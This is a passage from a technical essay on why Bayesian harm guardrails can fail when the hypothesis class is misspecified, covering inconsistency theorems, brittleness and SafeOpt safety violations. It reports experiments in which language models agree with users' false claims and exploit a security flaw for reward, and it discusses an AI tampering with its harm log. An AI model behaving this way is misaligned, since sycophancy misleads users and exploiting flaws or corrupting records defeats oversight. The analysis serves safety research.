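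Each head multiplies the ratio between the weights by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each tail divides it by 1.5. A surplus of 12 heads or 12 tails therefore puts more than 99% of the weight on one hypothesis. After 10,000 flips of a fair coin, the typical surplus is about 100, and a surplus of exactly 100 gives odds of 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1. In about 91% of such runs, the posterior puts over 99% on one of the two hypotheses, although both are equally wrong.

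The posterior never settles. The surplus is a random walk without drift, so it returns to zero infinitely often and eventually passes every level in both directions. The posterior weight of each hypothesis therefore keeps swinging between values near zero and values near one. These swings can take a very long time. In about half of all runs, the hypothesis that leads after 5,000 flips stays ahead until at least the 10,000th. Bengio and colleagues use a general version of this example to show that convergence requires the truth to have positive prior weight.

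Suppose that some action has a 20% chance of harm under the 60% hypothesis and a 0.1% chance under the other, and that the guardrail uses the plausible set with α = 0.0005. If either hypothesis were true, it would have at most a 0.1% chance of ever leaving the set. But if the coin is fair, each hypothesis is certain to leave at some point. In about 85% of runs, only one of them is in the set after 10,000 flips. The harm bound in those runs is either 20% or 0.1%, depending on which hypothesis the flips happened to favor.

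Exact ties are unusual. Kleijn and van der Vaart give an example with normal distributions, where the true mean is 0 and the class allows only means of at least 1 or at most −1. They call this situation "somewhat artificial". But a near tie behaves much like an exact one for a long time. If the coin lands heads 50.1% of the time, the 60% hypothesis is the closest, but it takes about 250,000 flips for its advantage to outgrow the random variation.

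For independent data, the floor can still hold in a misspecified class if the class is *convex*, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. Kleijn and van der Vaart's 2006 paper considers such classes, in which the expected likelihood ratio of any hypothesis to the closest one is at most 1. This inequality replaces the failed cancellation, so W for the closest hypothesis is again a supermartingale, and the floor holds if the prior gives that hypothesis positive weight. The two coins do not form a convex class, because their even mixture is a fair coin, which the class lacks. Even in a convex class, the floor applies only to the closest hypothesis, and the harm bound is valid only if that hypothesis doesn't understate the harm.

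### When the better fit is wrong about harm

The KL divergence weights prediction errors by how often the relevant situations occur in the data. Errors about routine events therefore dominate it, and errors about rare or untried actions may contribute nothing.

Suppose a system observes a routine yes-or-no event that happens half the time. It is also considering an action it has never tried, which has a 20% chance of causing harm. A careless hypothesis gives the correct probability for the routine event but puts the chance of harm at one in a million. A cautious hypothesis gives the correct chance of harm but puts the probability of the routine event at 57%. That error lowers its log-likelihood by an average of about 0.01 nats (natural-log units) per observation.

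Both hypotheses are wrong, and they start with equal weights. With α = 0.0005, the cautious hypothesis leaves the plausible set once the careless one has about 2,000 times its weight. The natural logarithm of 2,000 is 7.6, so this takes about 760 observations on average, though the number varies considerably between runs. The harm bound then drops from 20% to one in a million, even though none of the observations up to that point had anything to do with harm.

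A smaller α only delays the point at which the cautious hypothesis drops out of the set. Even at 10⁻¹⁴, the value Cohen and colleagues used in their simulated travel agency, it lasts only about 3,200 observations on average. In the realizable case, a small enough α keeps the true hypothesis in the set indefinitely with high probability. Here the cautious hypothesis keeps losing weight, however slowly, so it eventually drops out for any fixed α.

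Seeing some harm may not be enough to keep the cautious hypothesis in the set either. Suppose instead that the routine activity itself causes harm once in 1,000 observations. The cautious hypothesis predicts this rate exactly, and the careless one again predicts one in a million. Each harmful event multiplies the odds in favor of the cautious hypothesis by 1,000. But harm is so rare that the cautious hypothesis gains only about 0.006 nats per observation from predicting it better, and it still loses 0.01 from predicting the routine event worse. It leaves the set after about 1,900 observations on average, by which time the system would typically have seen about two harmful events.

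Conversely, a single strange observation can outweigh a great deal of ordinary evidence. As Jewson explains, the penalty for a wrong prediction has no upper limit, because the logarithm of a probability goes to minus infinity as the probability goes to zero. Slightly changing a model's tails or removing one outlier can therefore lead to very different conclusions. If one hypothesis gives a faulty sensor reading a probability of 10⁻⁹ and another gives it 10⁻³, that reading shifts the log of their posterior ratio by 13.8, as much as 1,380 observations at 0.01 nats each. A glitch unrelated to harm could thus remove the cautious hypothesis from the plausible set or bring it back.

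### Harm and recorded harm

A system usually learns about harm from labels, such as entries in an accident log or the judgments of human reviewers. In the earlier log example, one hypothesis described harm and another described recorded harm. As long as the log worked, they predicted the same data, so the ratio of their weights stayed constant.

When the log fails, the data come from the process that the recorded-harm hypothesis describes. Bengio and colleagues note that the harm hypothesis then loses weight relative to it on average, "perhaps dramatically". Suppose the pump bursts and the log records no harm. If the harm hypothesis gives such an entry a probability of 0.1% and the recorded-harm hypothesis gives it nearly 100%, one missed accident divides the ratio of the first hypothesis's weight to the second's by about 1,000. Starting from equal weights, two missed accidents remove the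 harm hypothesis from the plausible set at α = 0.0005.

The hypothesis with the right meaning of harm leaves the set. It is correct about what happens to the pump but wrong about what the log contains, and the posterior depends only on the log. An engineer who looked at the posterior weights would see strong evidence for the other hypothesis, which would indeed predict future log entries better.

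Slower failures have the same effect. Suppose 5% of runs cause harm and reviewers overlook half of the cases. The hypothesis about harm predicts a harm label on 5% of runs, but only 2.5% get one. Its log-likelihood falls behind that of a hypothesis that predicts the labels correctly by 0.008 nats per run, so it leaves the set after about 950 runs on average.

Bengio and colleagues point out that the guardrail can very probably block the first attempt to tamper with the log if α is small enough and the hypothesis about harm counts tampering as harmful. This protects against an AI system that would otherwise corrupt its own records, but the guardrail can't prevent failures such as tired reviewers, broken sensors or harms that nobody notices for years. After such a failure, nothing guarantees that the hypothesis about harm stays in the set.

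A hypothesis that described both the harm and the recording errors would avoid the conflict, because it could predict few or no log entries after a burst without changing what "harm" means. But it would have to describe those errors accurately. Otherwise, a hypothesis that defined harm wrongly but predicted the labels slightly better would gradually displace it.

### Data that depend on the system's actions

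When a system acts, which hypothesis is closest depends on its own behavior as well as on the true process, because its actions determine which predictions the data test. In 2016, the economists Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo introduced the *Berk–Nash equilibrium* to describe such situations. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to AI.

For a given mix of actions, the closest hypothesis is the one with the smallest average KL divergence, weighted by how often the agent takes each action. A single action is a Berk–Nash equilibrium if it is the best choice for an agent that believes only in the hypothesis, or hypotheses, closest to the data that action produces. An agent at such an equilibrium has no reason to change its beliefs or its behavior, even if both are wrong. Some misspecified agents have no single-action equilibrium and keep switching between actions.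 A broader concept, *Berk–Nash rationalizability*, also includes the actions in such cycles.

Xu and colleagues' main example is an assistant that can either agree with a user's false belief or correct it. The user approves of each kind of answer with some fixed probability, and the assistant tries to maximize approval. Its hypotheses are misspecified because they treat agreement and honesty as opposite ends of one scale. If agreeing earns approval with probability θ, every hypothesis says that correcting earns it with probability 1 − θ. For an assistant that agrees in a share s of its answers, the closest value is

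θ* = s × (approval rate for agreeing) + (1 − s) × (1 − approval rate for correcting)

Suppose the true approval rates are 60% for agreeing and 80% for correcting. An assistant that always agrees estimates θ at 0.6 and predicts that correcting would earn approval only 40% of the time, so it continues to agree. An assistant that always corrects estimates θ at 0.2 and continues to correct. The table shows this case and two others.

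| True approval rates (agree, correct) | Estimates after always agreeing | Estimates after always correcting | Long-run behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 80% | 60%, 40% | 20%, 80% | Either habit sustains itself |
| 20%, 40% | 20%, 80% | 60%, 40% | The assistant keeps switching |
| 40%, 80% | 40%, 60% | 20%, 80% | The assistant corrects |

An assistant that knew the true rates would correct the user in all three cases. With the misspecified hypotheses, correcting is the only rationalizable action when it earns approval more than half the time and agreeing earns it less than half the time. Making honesty more rewarding than agreement is therefore not enough to guarantee honesty. Xu and colleagues get the same result for hallucination by relabeling the two actions, with fluent falsehoods in place of agreement.

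A guardrail can create a similar loop. Blocked actions produce no data, so the closest hypothesis is the one that best fits the permitted actions. In the example of the untried action, the guardrail blocks the action at first, and the system sees only routine events, which favor the careless hypothesis. Once the cautious hypothesis has left the plausible set, the guardrail permits the action. Harmful events should then correct the mistake, because each is 200,000 times as probable under the cautious hypothesis, a difference of 12.2 nats. But after 10,000 routine observations, the careless hypothesis leads by about 100 nats, so it would take at least eight harmful events to bring the cautious hypothesis back into the set.

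### The experiments in *Epistemic Traps*

Xu and colleagues argue that sycophancy, hallucination and strategic deception in language models are rational responses to misspecified beliefs. They tested this with six models, including GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. The models' weights stayed fixed, but each prompt included the last ten actions and their rewards, and Xu and colleagues treated the model's response to this history as a form of Bayesian updating.

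In the first experiment, a user made false statements, such as that the earth is flat, and the model chose between "agree" and "correct". The system prompt told it to maximize a "User Satisfaction Score" and to look at the history to see what earned rewards. The researchers tried a 10 × 10 grid of approval rates, with ten runs of 50 steps at each point, and measured behavior over the last fifth of each run.

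The results broadly matched the predictions. The models reliably corrected the user when correcting was rewarded more than half the time and agreeing less than half. When both rates were high, the share of sycophantic answers varied widely, as expected if either habit can sustain itself. When both were low, the models switched between correcting and agreeing most often.

This pattern is weak evidence for misspecification, because simpler explanations predict much the same pattern. An agent that repeats an action after a reward and changes it after a failure will switch most often when both rewards are rare. An agent with correct hypotheses can also get stuck on a fairly good action if it doesn't explore, since it never learns that the other is better. A memory of ten steps makes this more likely. Xu and colleagues compare their predictions with those of an agent that already knows the true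 approval rates, which rules out perfect knowledge but not ordinary learning with little exploration. A more direct test would be to ask the models to predict the reward for the action they had not been taking. Under the proposed misspecification, a model that had seen agreement succeed 80% of the time would predict a 20% success rate for correcting.

The second experiment concerned deception. The model could report a security flaw for a guaranteed reward of 10, or exploit it for a reward of 100 with some risk of being caught and losing 100. Exploiting has the higher expected reward if the probability of being caught is below 45%. In the theory, the agent's beliefs about this probability are confined to a fixed interval. The agent always exploits the flaw if the whole interval lies below 45%, and always reports it if the whole interval lies above. If the interval includes values on both sides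 and the true risk is above 45%, reporting is an equilibrium but exploiting remains rationalizable, since an agent that always reports never learns the risk of exploiting.

The researchers used system prompts to create these three types of agent and varied the true risk from 0 to 100%. The overconfident agents exploited the flaw nearly every time, even when they were almost certain to be caught. The pessimistic agents almost never did, even when there was no risk at all. The agents with the intermediate interval exploited the flaw less often as the risk rose, but many still did so sometimes when the risk was above 45%.

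However, the prompts contained the beliefs that the experiment was supposed to study. The overconfident agent's prompt put the risk below 10% and included the words "you rarely update this belief, even after failures". The pessimistic agent's prompt put the risk above 90% and made safety the agent's highest priority. The intermediate agent's prompt instructed the model to calculate the observed frequency and keep it between 10% and 60%. The results show that language models can follow instructions to hold a fixed belief and act on it, but not that training produces such beliefs or that misspecification causes the deception other researchers have observed. The theoretical result about deception depends on where the interval lies relative to 45%, and Xu and colleagues themselves say that whether the interval contains the true risk is irrelevant to it.

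They also criticize guaranteed safe AI, because a policy can pass verification against a wrong world model and still be catastrophic. This criticism is sound and does not depend on the experiments. They propose instead to call a system safe only if all its rationalizable actions are safe. Checking this generally requires knowledge of the true process, which the designers lack.

Xu and colleagues prefer a remedy that avoids that requirement. It makes optimistic beliefs impossible, for example by using a component that cannot output a risk below a fixed minimum. A uniform minimum achieves little for a harm guardrail. If the minimum is above the rejection threshold, the guardrail blocks every action, and if it is below, no decision changes. A minimum that applied only to dangerous kinds of action could help, but the designers would have to know in advance which kinds are dangerous.

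## Proved and simulated cases of Bayesian inconsistency

A guardrail with a wrong hypothesis class could still work reasonably well if its posterior settled on the best hypothesis in the class. Kleijn and van der Vaart's theorem guarantees this only for some classes and priors. In other cases, the posterior keeps favoring hypotheses much worse than the best one however much data the system collects, which statisticians call *inconsistency*.

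### One good classifier and infinitely many worse ones

A *classifier* predicts a yes-or-no label, such as whether an action will cause harm, from the features of each case. *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* (Grünwald and Langford, 2004) constructs a problem in which Bayes' rule never converges to the best classifier in a countable class.

Each example in their problem has a label, set by a fair coin toss, and infinitely many yes-or-no features. Each classifier copies one feature as its prediction. The good classifier's feature matches the label 80% of the time, so its error rate is 20%. The bad classifiers copy the other features, which all match the label on easy examples and are independent fair coin tosses on hard ones. If 70% of examples are hard, every bad classifier has an error rate of 0.7 × 0.5, or 35%.

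Grünwald and Langford pair each classifier with an error rate θ so that it assigns probabilities to labels, as Bayes' rule requires. They assume θ is the same for every example. If the classifier gets e of m labels wrong, the likelihood of the pair is θ^e × (1 − θ)^(m − e). The closest hypothesis in this class is the good classifier with θ = 0.2.

With enough data, the good classifier gets more posterior weight than any particular bad one, but there are infinitely many bad ones. A bad classifier labels all m examples correctly with probability 2^(−0.7m), the chance of winning about 0.7m coin tosses, so one with no errors is likely to appear somewhere around position 2^(0.7m) on the list. If the kth classifier has a prior weight of roughly 1/k, this error-free classifier has a prior weight of about 2^(−0.7m) and a likelihood of 1. The good classifier has a fixed prior weight, but its errors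 reduce its likelihood to about 2^(−0.72m). The error-free classifier therefore has more posterior weight, by a factor that grows with m. It soon makes errors on further examples, but by then another bad classifier further down the list has made none.

| | Good classifier | Lucky bad classifier |
|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 20% | 35% |
| Errors on m past examples | 0.20m | 0 |
| −log₂ of prior weight | constant | 0.70m |
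| −log₂ of likelihood | 0.72m | 0 |
| Total (lower means more posterior weight) | 0.72m | 0.70m |
| Occam's Razor score (lower is better) | 0.20 | 0.49 |

The table leaves out terms that are negligible for large m. The figure of 0.72 is the entropy, in bits, of a coin that lands heads 20% of the time, and the argument works as long as the bad classifiers' error rate is below half of that, or 0.36. The theorem therefore implies that when the best available error rate is 0.20, the Bayesian error rate can be arbitrarily close to 0.36, with probability approaching one as data accumulate. This gap of 0.16 is the largest the construction allows.

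The result covers both the single most probable classifier and the full Bayesian classifier, which takes a vote weighted by the posterior. A vote can be more accurate than the individual classifiers. To prevent this, Grünwald and Langford make the bad classifiers wrong on slightly more than half of the hard examples.

The posterior is also overconfident. The most probable hypothesis pairs the lucky classifier with an error rate of zero, when its true error rate is 35%. For any fixed α, the good classifier eventually drops out of the plausible set, even if it starts with 99% of the prior weight. In a realizable problem, any positive prior weight would eventually be enough to keep it in the set.

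The theorem still holds in a variant of the problem where the flaw in the hypothesis class is quite ordinary. In this variant, the good classifier makes errors only on hard examples, and no other use of the features would predict the labels better, so the only false assumption is that errors are equally likely on every example.

A different learner succeeds with the same classifiers and the same prior. It chooses the classifier with the lowest value of

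error rate on the data + √((ln(1 / prior weight) + ln m) / 2m)

For the lucky classifier, the second term is about 0.49, so the learner picks the good classifier, whose score is near 0.20. The formula comes from the *Occam's Razor bound*, an upper limit on the true error rate that holds for all the classifiers at once with high probability. Its proof requires independent examples but no assumption about the process that generates them. Grünwald and Langford prove that this learner's error rate converges to the lowest in the class for any prior that gives every classifier positive weight.

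A guarantee is therefore possible without realizability, but it is weaker than a harm bound. Like a test result, it limits only the average error over examples drawn in the same way as the data.

The theorem is directly relevant to countable classes of world models. A program that copies feature number k needs about log₂ k bits to specify k. If the prior gives a program of L bits a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, this program's weight is roughly 1/k, which is the kind of prior the theorem requires. Priors that fall off faster reduce the excess error but don't eliminate it. If the weights fall as 1/k², the Bayesian error rate can still be about 2% when the best error rate in the class is 1%.

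The class of all programs would avoid this failure because it would include a program that describes the easy and hard examples correctly. The failure can occur when a class lacks the truth but is large enough to contain infinitely many hypotheses that fit the data by chance. In a finite class, only finitely many classifiers can do so, and the posterior eventually favors the good one.

Grünwald and Langford concede that their way of turning classifiers into probabilities is a weak point. Statisticians mostly use it for classifiers with numerical outputs, and they usually give decision trees a separate error rate for each branch. Making the class convex by adding all mixtures of its members would make the posterior converge, but possibly to a mixture that classifies worse than the good classifier.

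### Regression with easy points

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) found a similar failure in ordinary linear regression, using simulations instead of a proof, in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*. The task is to predict Y from a list of input variables. Model 0 uses none of them, model 1 uses the first, model 2 uses the first two, and so on up to model 50 or 100. A Bayesian learner gives each model a prior weight and averages over all of them.

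The models are *homoskedastic*, meaning that they assume constant noise variance, but the data are *heteroskedastic*, with a variance that differs between points. A coin toss decides whether each point is easy or ordinary. At an easy point, Y and all the inputs are exactly zero. At an ordinary point, Y is 0.1 times the sum of the first four inputs, plus noise with a variance of 1/20. The closest hypothesis, which belongs to model 4, has the correct coefficients and a noise variance of 1/40, the average over the two kinds of point. In a control experiment without easy points, the noise variance is 1/40 everywhere, so the same hypothesis is exactly true.

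In the control experiment, the learner quickly found model 4 and predicted well, whether the largest model had 50 inputs or 100. When the data included the easy points, the posterior weight moved to models with far too many inputs, and the learner predicted poorly and underestimated its prediction errors. It eventually recovered, but needed much more data with 100 inputs than with 50. This suggests that the learner would never recover with infinitely many models, though Grünwald and van Ommen did not prove it.

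In a version of the experiment with polynomial curves, the learner did well when it saw only the ordinary points but overfit when it also saw the easy points, even though the easy points lie exactly on the correct line.

The explanation depends on how Bayes' rule scores a model that contains many hypotheses. The probability that a model M gives to the data is a product of successive predictions:

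P(z₁, …, zₙ | M) = P(z₁ | M) × P(z₂ | z₁, M) × … × P(zₙ | z₁, …, zₙ₋₁, M)

Each factor is an average over all the hypotheses in the model, weighted by how well they fit the earlier data. A model can therefore gain weight because its mixture predicts well, even if each hypothesis in it predicts badly.

A simplified calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a model contains many wrong regression functions, each with noise variance 1/80. They all give the correct value of zero at the easy points, but at the ordinary points they scatter around the correct value with variance 3/80. Their mixture has variance 1/80 at the easy points and 1/80 + 3/80 = 1/20 at the ordinary ones, so it imitates the varying noise that no single hypothesis in the class can represent.

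| Predictor | Variance at easy points | Variance at ordinary points | Average log-likelihood per point, relative to the best hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single hypothesis | 1/40 | 1/40 | 0 |
| Typical member of the mixture | 1/80 | 1/80 | −0.90 |
| Mixture | 1/80 | 1/20 | +0.25 |

Many hypotheses that are each much worse than the best one can together outweigh it. More data would normally rule them out by showing which functions are wrong. A model with more inputs has more ways to be wrong, so the worse hypotheses outweigh the best one for longer.

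Grünwald and van Ommen call this effect *hypercompression*. They point out that standard Bayes is fine if the only goal is a high average log-likelihood, but causes trouble when the posterior is used for something else, such as predicting the value of Y. A harm bound is another such use. It evaluates the hypotheses in the plausible set individually, and here each of them would be worse than the hypothesis they displaced.

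They call their example "evilly chosen" and say that whether real data produce such effects needs further study. Cross-validation and two standard model selection criteria also did badly on these data, so the problem isn't limited to Bayesian methods. The remedy they propose, SafeBayes, lowers the learning rate.

### When the truth is only a limit of hypotheses

Bayesian inference can also fail in problems that statisticians would normally call well specified. For example, a uniform prior on the pump's trip rate gives the exact rate of 35% zero weight but gives every interval around it positive probability, so 35% is in the prior's *topological support*. The harm bound requires positive prior weight on the exact hypothesis, which is a stronger condition.

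*Nonparametric Bayesian Classification* explains that when there are finitely many possible observations, such as whether or not a sensor trips, the posterior is consistent for exactly those truths that are in the prior's support. This can fail when there are infinitely many possible observations. Freedman gave the classic counterexample in 1963, in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case*. Sullivan (2015), in *Bayesian Brittleness*, summarizes it using geometric distributions, which describe the number of failures before the first success. The data come from the distribution with a success probability of 1/4, which is in the prior's support, but the posterior converges to the one with a success probability of 3/4.

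A simple construction shows how this can happen. For each number k, one hypothesis is the true distribution with all counts above k removed and the rest rescaled. This hypothesis has prior weight e^(−2^k). These weights add up to about 0.52, and the remaining 0.48 goes to the wrong distribution, which has a success probability of 3/4. The cut-off hypotheses approach the truth as k grows, so every neighborhood of the truth has positive prior probability.

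The largest of 100 observations is typically about 16, which eliminates every hypothesis with a cut-off below 16. Those with higher cut-offs have a total prior weight of about e^(−65,536). The likelihood of the wrong distribution is only about e^(−220) times that of the truth, but this is still vastly more than e^(−65,536). The wrong distribution therefore gets nearly all the posterior weight, and its lead keeps growing with more observations.

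The prior weights near the truth shrink too fast for the data to overcome. The cut-off hypotheses are close to the truth in the sense that a cut-off at 50, for example, changes the probability of any event by less than one in a million. But a single count above 50 rules that hypothesis out, so its KL divergence from the truth is infinite. Lorraine Schwartz's 1965 consistency theorem excludes such cases. *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors* (2019) explains that the theorem requires positive prior probability in every KL neighborhood of the truth and data that can distinguish the truth from distant alternatives.

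Giving the truth itself positive prior weight also solves the problem. If the true distribution were added to the class with a prior weight of only 10⁻³⁰, it would overtake the wrong one after about 31 observations on average. In a countable class, every member can have positive weight, so Freedman's counterexample can't arise if the truth is a member. The class of cut-off hypotheses is also countable, but it fails because the truth is a limit of its members and not itself a member.

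The same distinction applies to a prior over programs. Some processes have probabilities that no program can compute exactly, so they are only limits of the hypotheses in the class. For a single trip rate, this does little harm to prediction. Programs that approximate the rate closely have a small KL divergence from the truth and positive prior weight, so the posterior concentrates near the true rate. But no single program keeps its weight forever, because better approximations eventually outweigh it. The floor on the posterior weight of the true hypothesis therefore does not apply, since the class does not contain the true hypothesis.

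Later counterexamples are closer to statistical practice. *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1986) shows that even the Dirichlet prior, a standard choice for unknown distributions, can give inconsistent estimates of the center of a set of measurements when the shape of the error distribution is unknown. The earlier *On Inconsistent Bayes Estimates in the Discrete Case* (Freedman and Diaconis, 1983) starts from a class of priors that are always consistent for whole-number data. It shows that adding positive weight on a single hypothesis, such as one the analyst favors, can make such a prior inconsistent.

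The form of the prior can matter as much as the model class. *Consistency of Bayes estimates for nonparametric regression* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1998) studies a sequence of regression models in which each model uses one more yes-or-no input than the last. The estimates are consistent for every true function when the priors within each model are normal, but inconsistency is "the rule" when those priors are flat.

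According to *Criteria for posterior consistency* (2013), Freedman's counterexamples badly damaged the reputation of Bayesian methods for infinite-dimensional problems, which was hard to justify because Schwartz's theorem was already available. The misspecified examples are more serious for a guardrail. Grünwald and Langford point out that Diaconis and Freedman's counterexamples require the true distribution to have zero prior weight, whereas in their own example the best hypothesis can have any prior weight below one.

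### Small changes to the model

Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2015), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, asked how much a posterior can change when the hypotheses change slightly. They start with hypotheses indexed by a parameter θ and a prior over θ, then keep the prior and replace each hypothesis with another within a small distance of it. They measure distance by *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event, or by the Prokhorov metric, which also tolerates small shifts in the observed values.

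The theorem concerns measurements of limited precision. However small the permitted change to the model, once the measurements are precise enough, the altered models can give posterior estimates of a quantity that cover the whole range of values it takes in the original class. This is true for any number of observations, whatever their values, and for most standard models of continuous data. Two analysts with nearly identical models and the same data could therefore reach opposite conclusions.

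Owhadi and colleagues illustrate this by estimating the mean of an unknown distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 after a single observation at 0.5. In the original model, the posterior estimate is 0.5. The altered model has a notch at 0.5 where the probability density is a billion times lower, but only when the parameter θ is below 0.999. The notch is so narrow that the total variation distance between the two models is negligible. But the observation falls inside it, so Bayes' rule practically eliminates every θ below 0.999, and the estimate jumps to nearly 1.

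A second theorem concerns incomplete priors. In *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World*, Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2015) suppose that an analyst specifies a prior only for the first k moments of a distribution, such as its mean and variance. However large k is, priors that agree on these moments can give posterior estimates of the mean anywhere between 0 and 1 if the measurements are precise enough.

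After a first version of this work circulated in 2013, critics objected that the altered models are adversarial. In an example from *Is Bayesian inference "brittle"?* (Wallstrom and Higdon, 2013), four observations between 0.15 and 0.40 lead to a sensible posterior estimate of 0.26. Notches at those four points can raise the estimate above 0.99, even though four such low observations have a probability of about 10⁻³⁸ under the remaining hypotheses. The notches can't be chosen without first seeing the data, and even then nobody would find them plausible.

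Owhadi and colleagues reply that any search for the worst case depends on the data, so this objection would rule out the whole practice of testing Bayesian conclusions against a range of priors. They also show that the problem doesn't require notches. In another example, the prior information limits the probability of some event to at most 50%. If each hypothesis may change the probability of each of n observations by a factor of up to γ in either direction, the highest possible posterior estimate becomes

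1 / (1 + γ^(−2n))

With a tolerance of 1% (γ = 1.01), the estimate can reach 98% after 200 observations. Of these results, this is the most relevant to a guardrail. A similar error, about 0.01 nats per observation, removed the cautious hypothesis about the untried action from the plausible set without an adversary having to choose the error.

Another objection is that total variation is the wrong measure, because changes confined to the observed values barely affect it. *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* (Sprungk, 2019) instead measures how much the log-likelihood of the actual data changes, averaged over the prior. By this measure the notch is a large change, since it lowers the log-likelihood by 20.7 for nearly every θ. The paper proves that sufficiently small changes of this kind cause only small changes in the posterior. But its bound on the posterior change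 is proportional to 1/Z, where Z is the average likelihood under the prior divided by the highest likelihood of any hypothesis. As the posterior concentrates, Z shrinks and the posterior can become more sensitive. In a finite class, Z can't fall below the smallest prior weight, so 1/Z is at most 1,024 for the 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses of the exploding bandit.

Evans, a statistician who reviewed a companion paper, argues that real measurements always have finite precision, so a paradox that disappears when everything is finite has little bearing on practice. He also suggests that the class of priors in the moment example is too large. The formulas of Owhadi and colleagues partly support him. If the prior specifies only the mean, a precision of about one part in a million is enough, by their bound, to push the highest estimate above 0.9 after a single observation. With ten moments,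 the same bound requires a precision of about 10⁻⁴⁴, far finer than any instrument can achieve.

Finite observations offer less protection when each hypothesis describes an entire history, as a world model does. A sequence of 100 binary sensor readings has about 10³⁰ possible outcomes. If a hypothesis gives the observed sequence a probability of 10⁻³⁰, lowering that probability to zero eliminates the hypothesis but moves it only about 10⁻³⁰ in total variation distance. Showing that a world model is close to the truth in total variation therefore does not show that it will keep its posterior weight.

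The brittleness theorems describe how far posterior conclusions could move if the hypotheses or the prior were different. They don't show that the posterior over a fixed countable class is wrong, so they don't contradict the harm bound. They matter mainly for approximate computation. Owhadi and colleagues warn that when a system uses each approximate posterior as the prior for its next update, accuracy in total variation may not be enough to keep the system stable. If the true hypothesis has a weight of 10⁻³⁰ and the approximation rounds it to zero, the error in total variation is only 10⁻³⁰, but no later observation can raise the hypothesis's weight above zero.

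## Safety violations measured in Bayesian optimization

Engineers often tune a machine by trying settings, and a bad setting can damage it. *Safe Bayesian optimization* is a family of algorithms that use a posterior over functions to choose which settings to try while avoiding unsafe ones. In its standard model, a computer can calculate this posterior exactly. If an algorithm violates its safety guarantee there, the cause must be the assumptions or how engineers turned the posterior into a safety limit, rather than approximate inference.

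### How SafeOpt works

Sui, Gotovos, Burdick and Krause introduced SafeOpt, the best-known of these algorithms, in 2015. Suppose an engineer is tuning the pump's controller. Each setting x has an unknown performance f(x), which the engineer can measure only with noise. A setting is unsafe if f(x) is below a threshold h. The engineer knows at least one safe setting to start from.

SafeOpt models f with a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of settings have a joint normal distribution. A *kernel* k(x, x′) gives the covariance between the values at two settings, and its *length scale* determines how quickly that covariance falls with distance. After measurements y with Gaussian noise of variance λ, the posterior for f(x) is normal, with

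mean μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ y

variance σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ k(x)

Here K contains the kernel values between the tested settings, and k(x) contains those between x and each tested setting. SafeOpt draws a confidence band μ(x) ± βσ(x), which should contain the whole function at every step with probability at least 1 − δ. It then repeats four steps:

1. Compute the band and keep only the part that lies inside all earlier bands.
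2. Add a setting x′ to the safe set if some setting x already in the set has a lower limit of at least h + L × distance(x, x′), where L is a known limit on the slope of f.
3. Within the safe set, find the settings that might be the best and those whose measurement might enlarge the set.
4. Test whichever of these has the widest band.

If the band holds, every setting in the safe set really is safe, so the guarantee depends on β. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, recommend values that a computer can evaluate. For λ below 1, their formula amounts to

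β = B + (R / √λ) × √(ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ))

The second term allows for noise, and R limits its size (for Gaussian noise, R is the standard deviation). B is an upper bound on the *norm* of f in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the space of functions that the kernel generates. The norm is larger for functions that take large values or vary sharply relative to the kernel.

If k(x, x) = 1, a function with a norm of 10 can reach a value of 10 at any setting. Before any measurements, σ is 1 everywhere, so β must be at least 10 for the band to contain every such function.

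Suppose the first measurement is 3, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and δ is 1%. The table shows the lower limit of the band at the tested setting and at an untested neighbor whose kernel value with it is 0.9.

| Choice of β | β | Lower limit, tested setting | Lower limit, untested neighbor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula with B = 10 | 13.7 | 1.6 | −3.4 |
| Formula with B = 2.5 | 6.2 | 2.4 | −0.1 |
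| Constant | 2 | 2.8 | 1.8 |

With a safety threshold of 0, a β of 2 lets SafeOpt extrapolate further from the untested neighbor. If the real function drops sharply there, SafeOpt can certify an unsafe setting. Later steps can't widen the band, because step 1 can only narrow it.

### Violation rates in simulation

Fiedler and colleagues found no implementation of SafeOpt that used a theoretically valid β. Programmers used a constant instead, usually 2, 3 or 4, because the older formulas were hard to evaluate and gave bands so wide that they could stop exploration altogether. If the Gaussian process is the right model, a β of 2 gives a band that contains the function's value at any single setting with 95% probability. The safety guarantee requires the bands to contain the whole function at every step.

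Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and drew 10,000 noisy datasets from each. With β = 2, the function left the band in 27% of the datasets on average. The rate varied between functions, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points.

They then ran SafeOpt itself 10,000 times on each of 100 functions. In the table below, a final performance of 100% means the algorithm found the best setting, and 0% means a result no better than the safety threshold. The last row is for LoSBO, their own alternative.

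| Algorithm | Runs that never got started | Runs with a violation | Same, for the worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0 | 0 | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 (too high) | 68.3% | 0 | 0 | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0 | 0 | 90.9% |

With the correct norm bound, SafeOpt met its safety guarantee. With B = 2.5, the average violation rate was 0.86%, still below the 1% that the theorem allows. But the guarantee is supposed to hold for each function separately, and on the worst one SafeOpt violated the constraint in 13.4% of runs. This matters to an engineer tuning a single machine, because its function could be the worst one.

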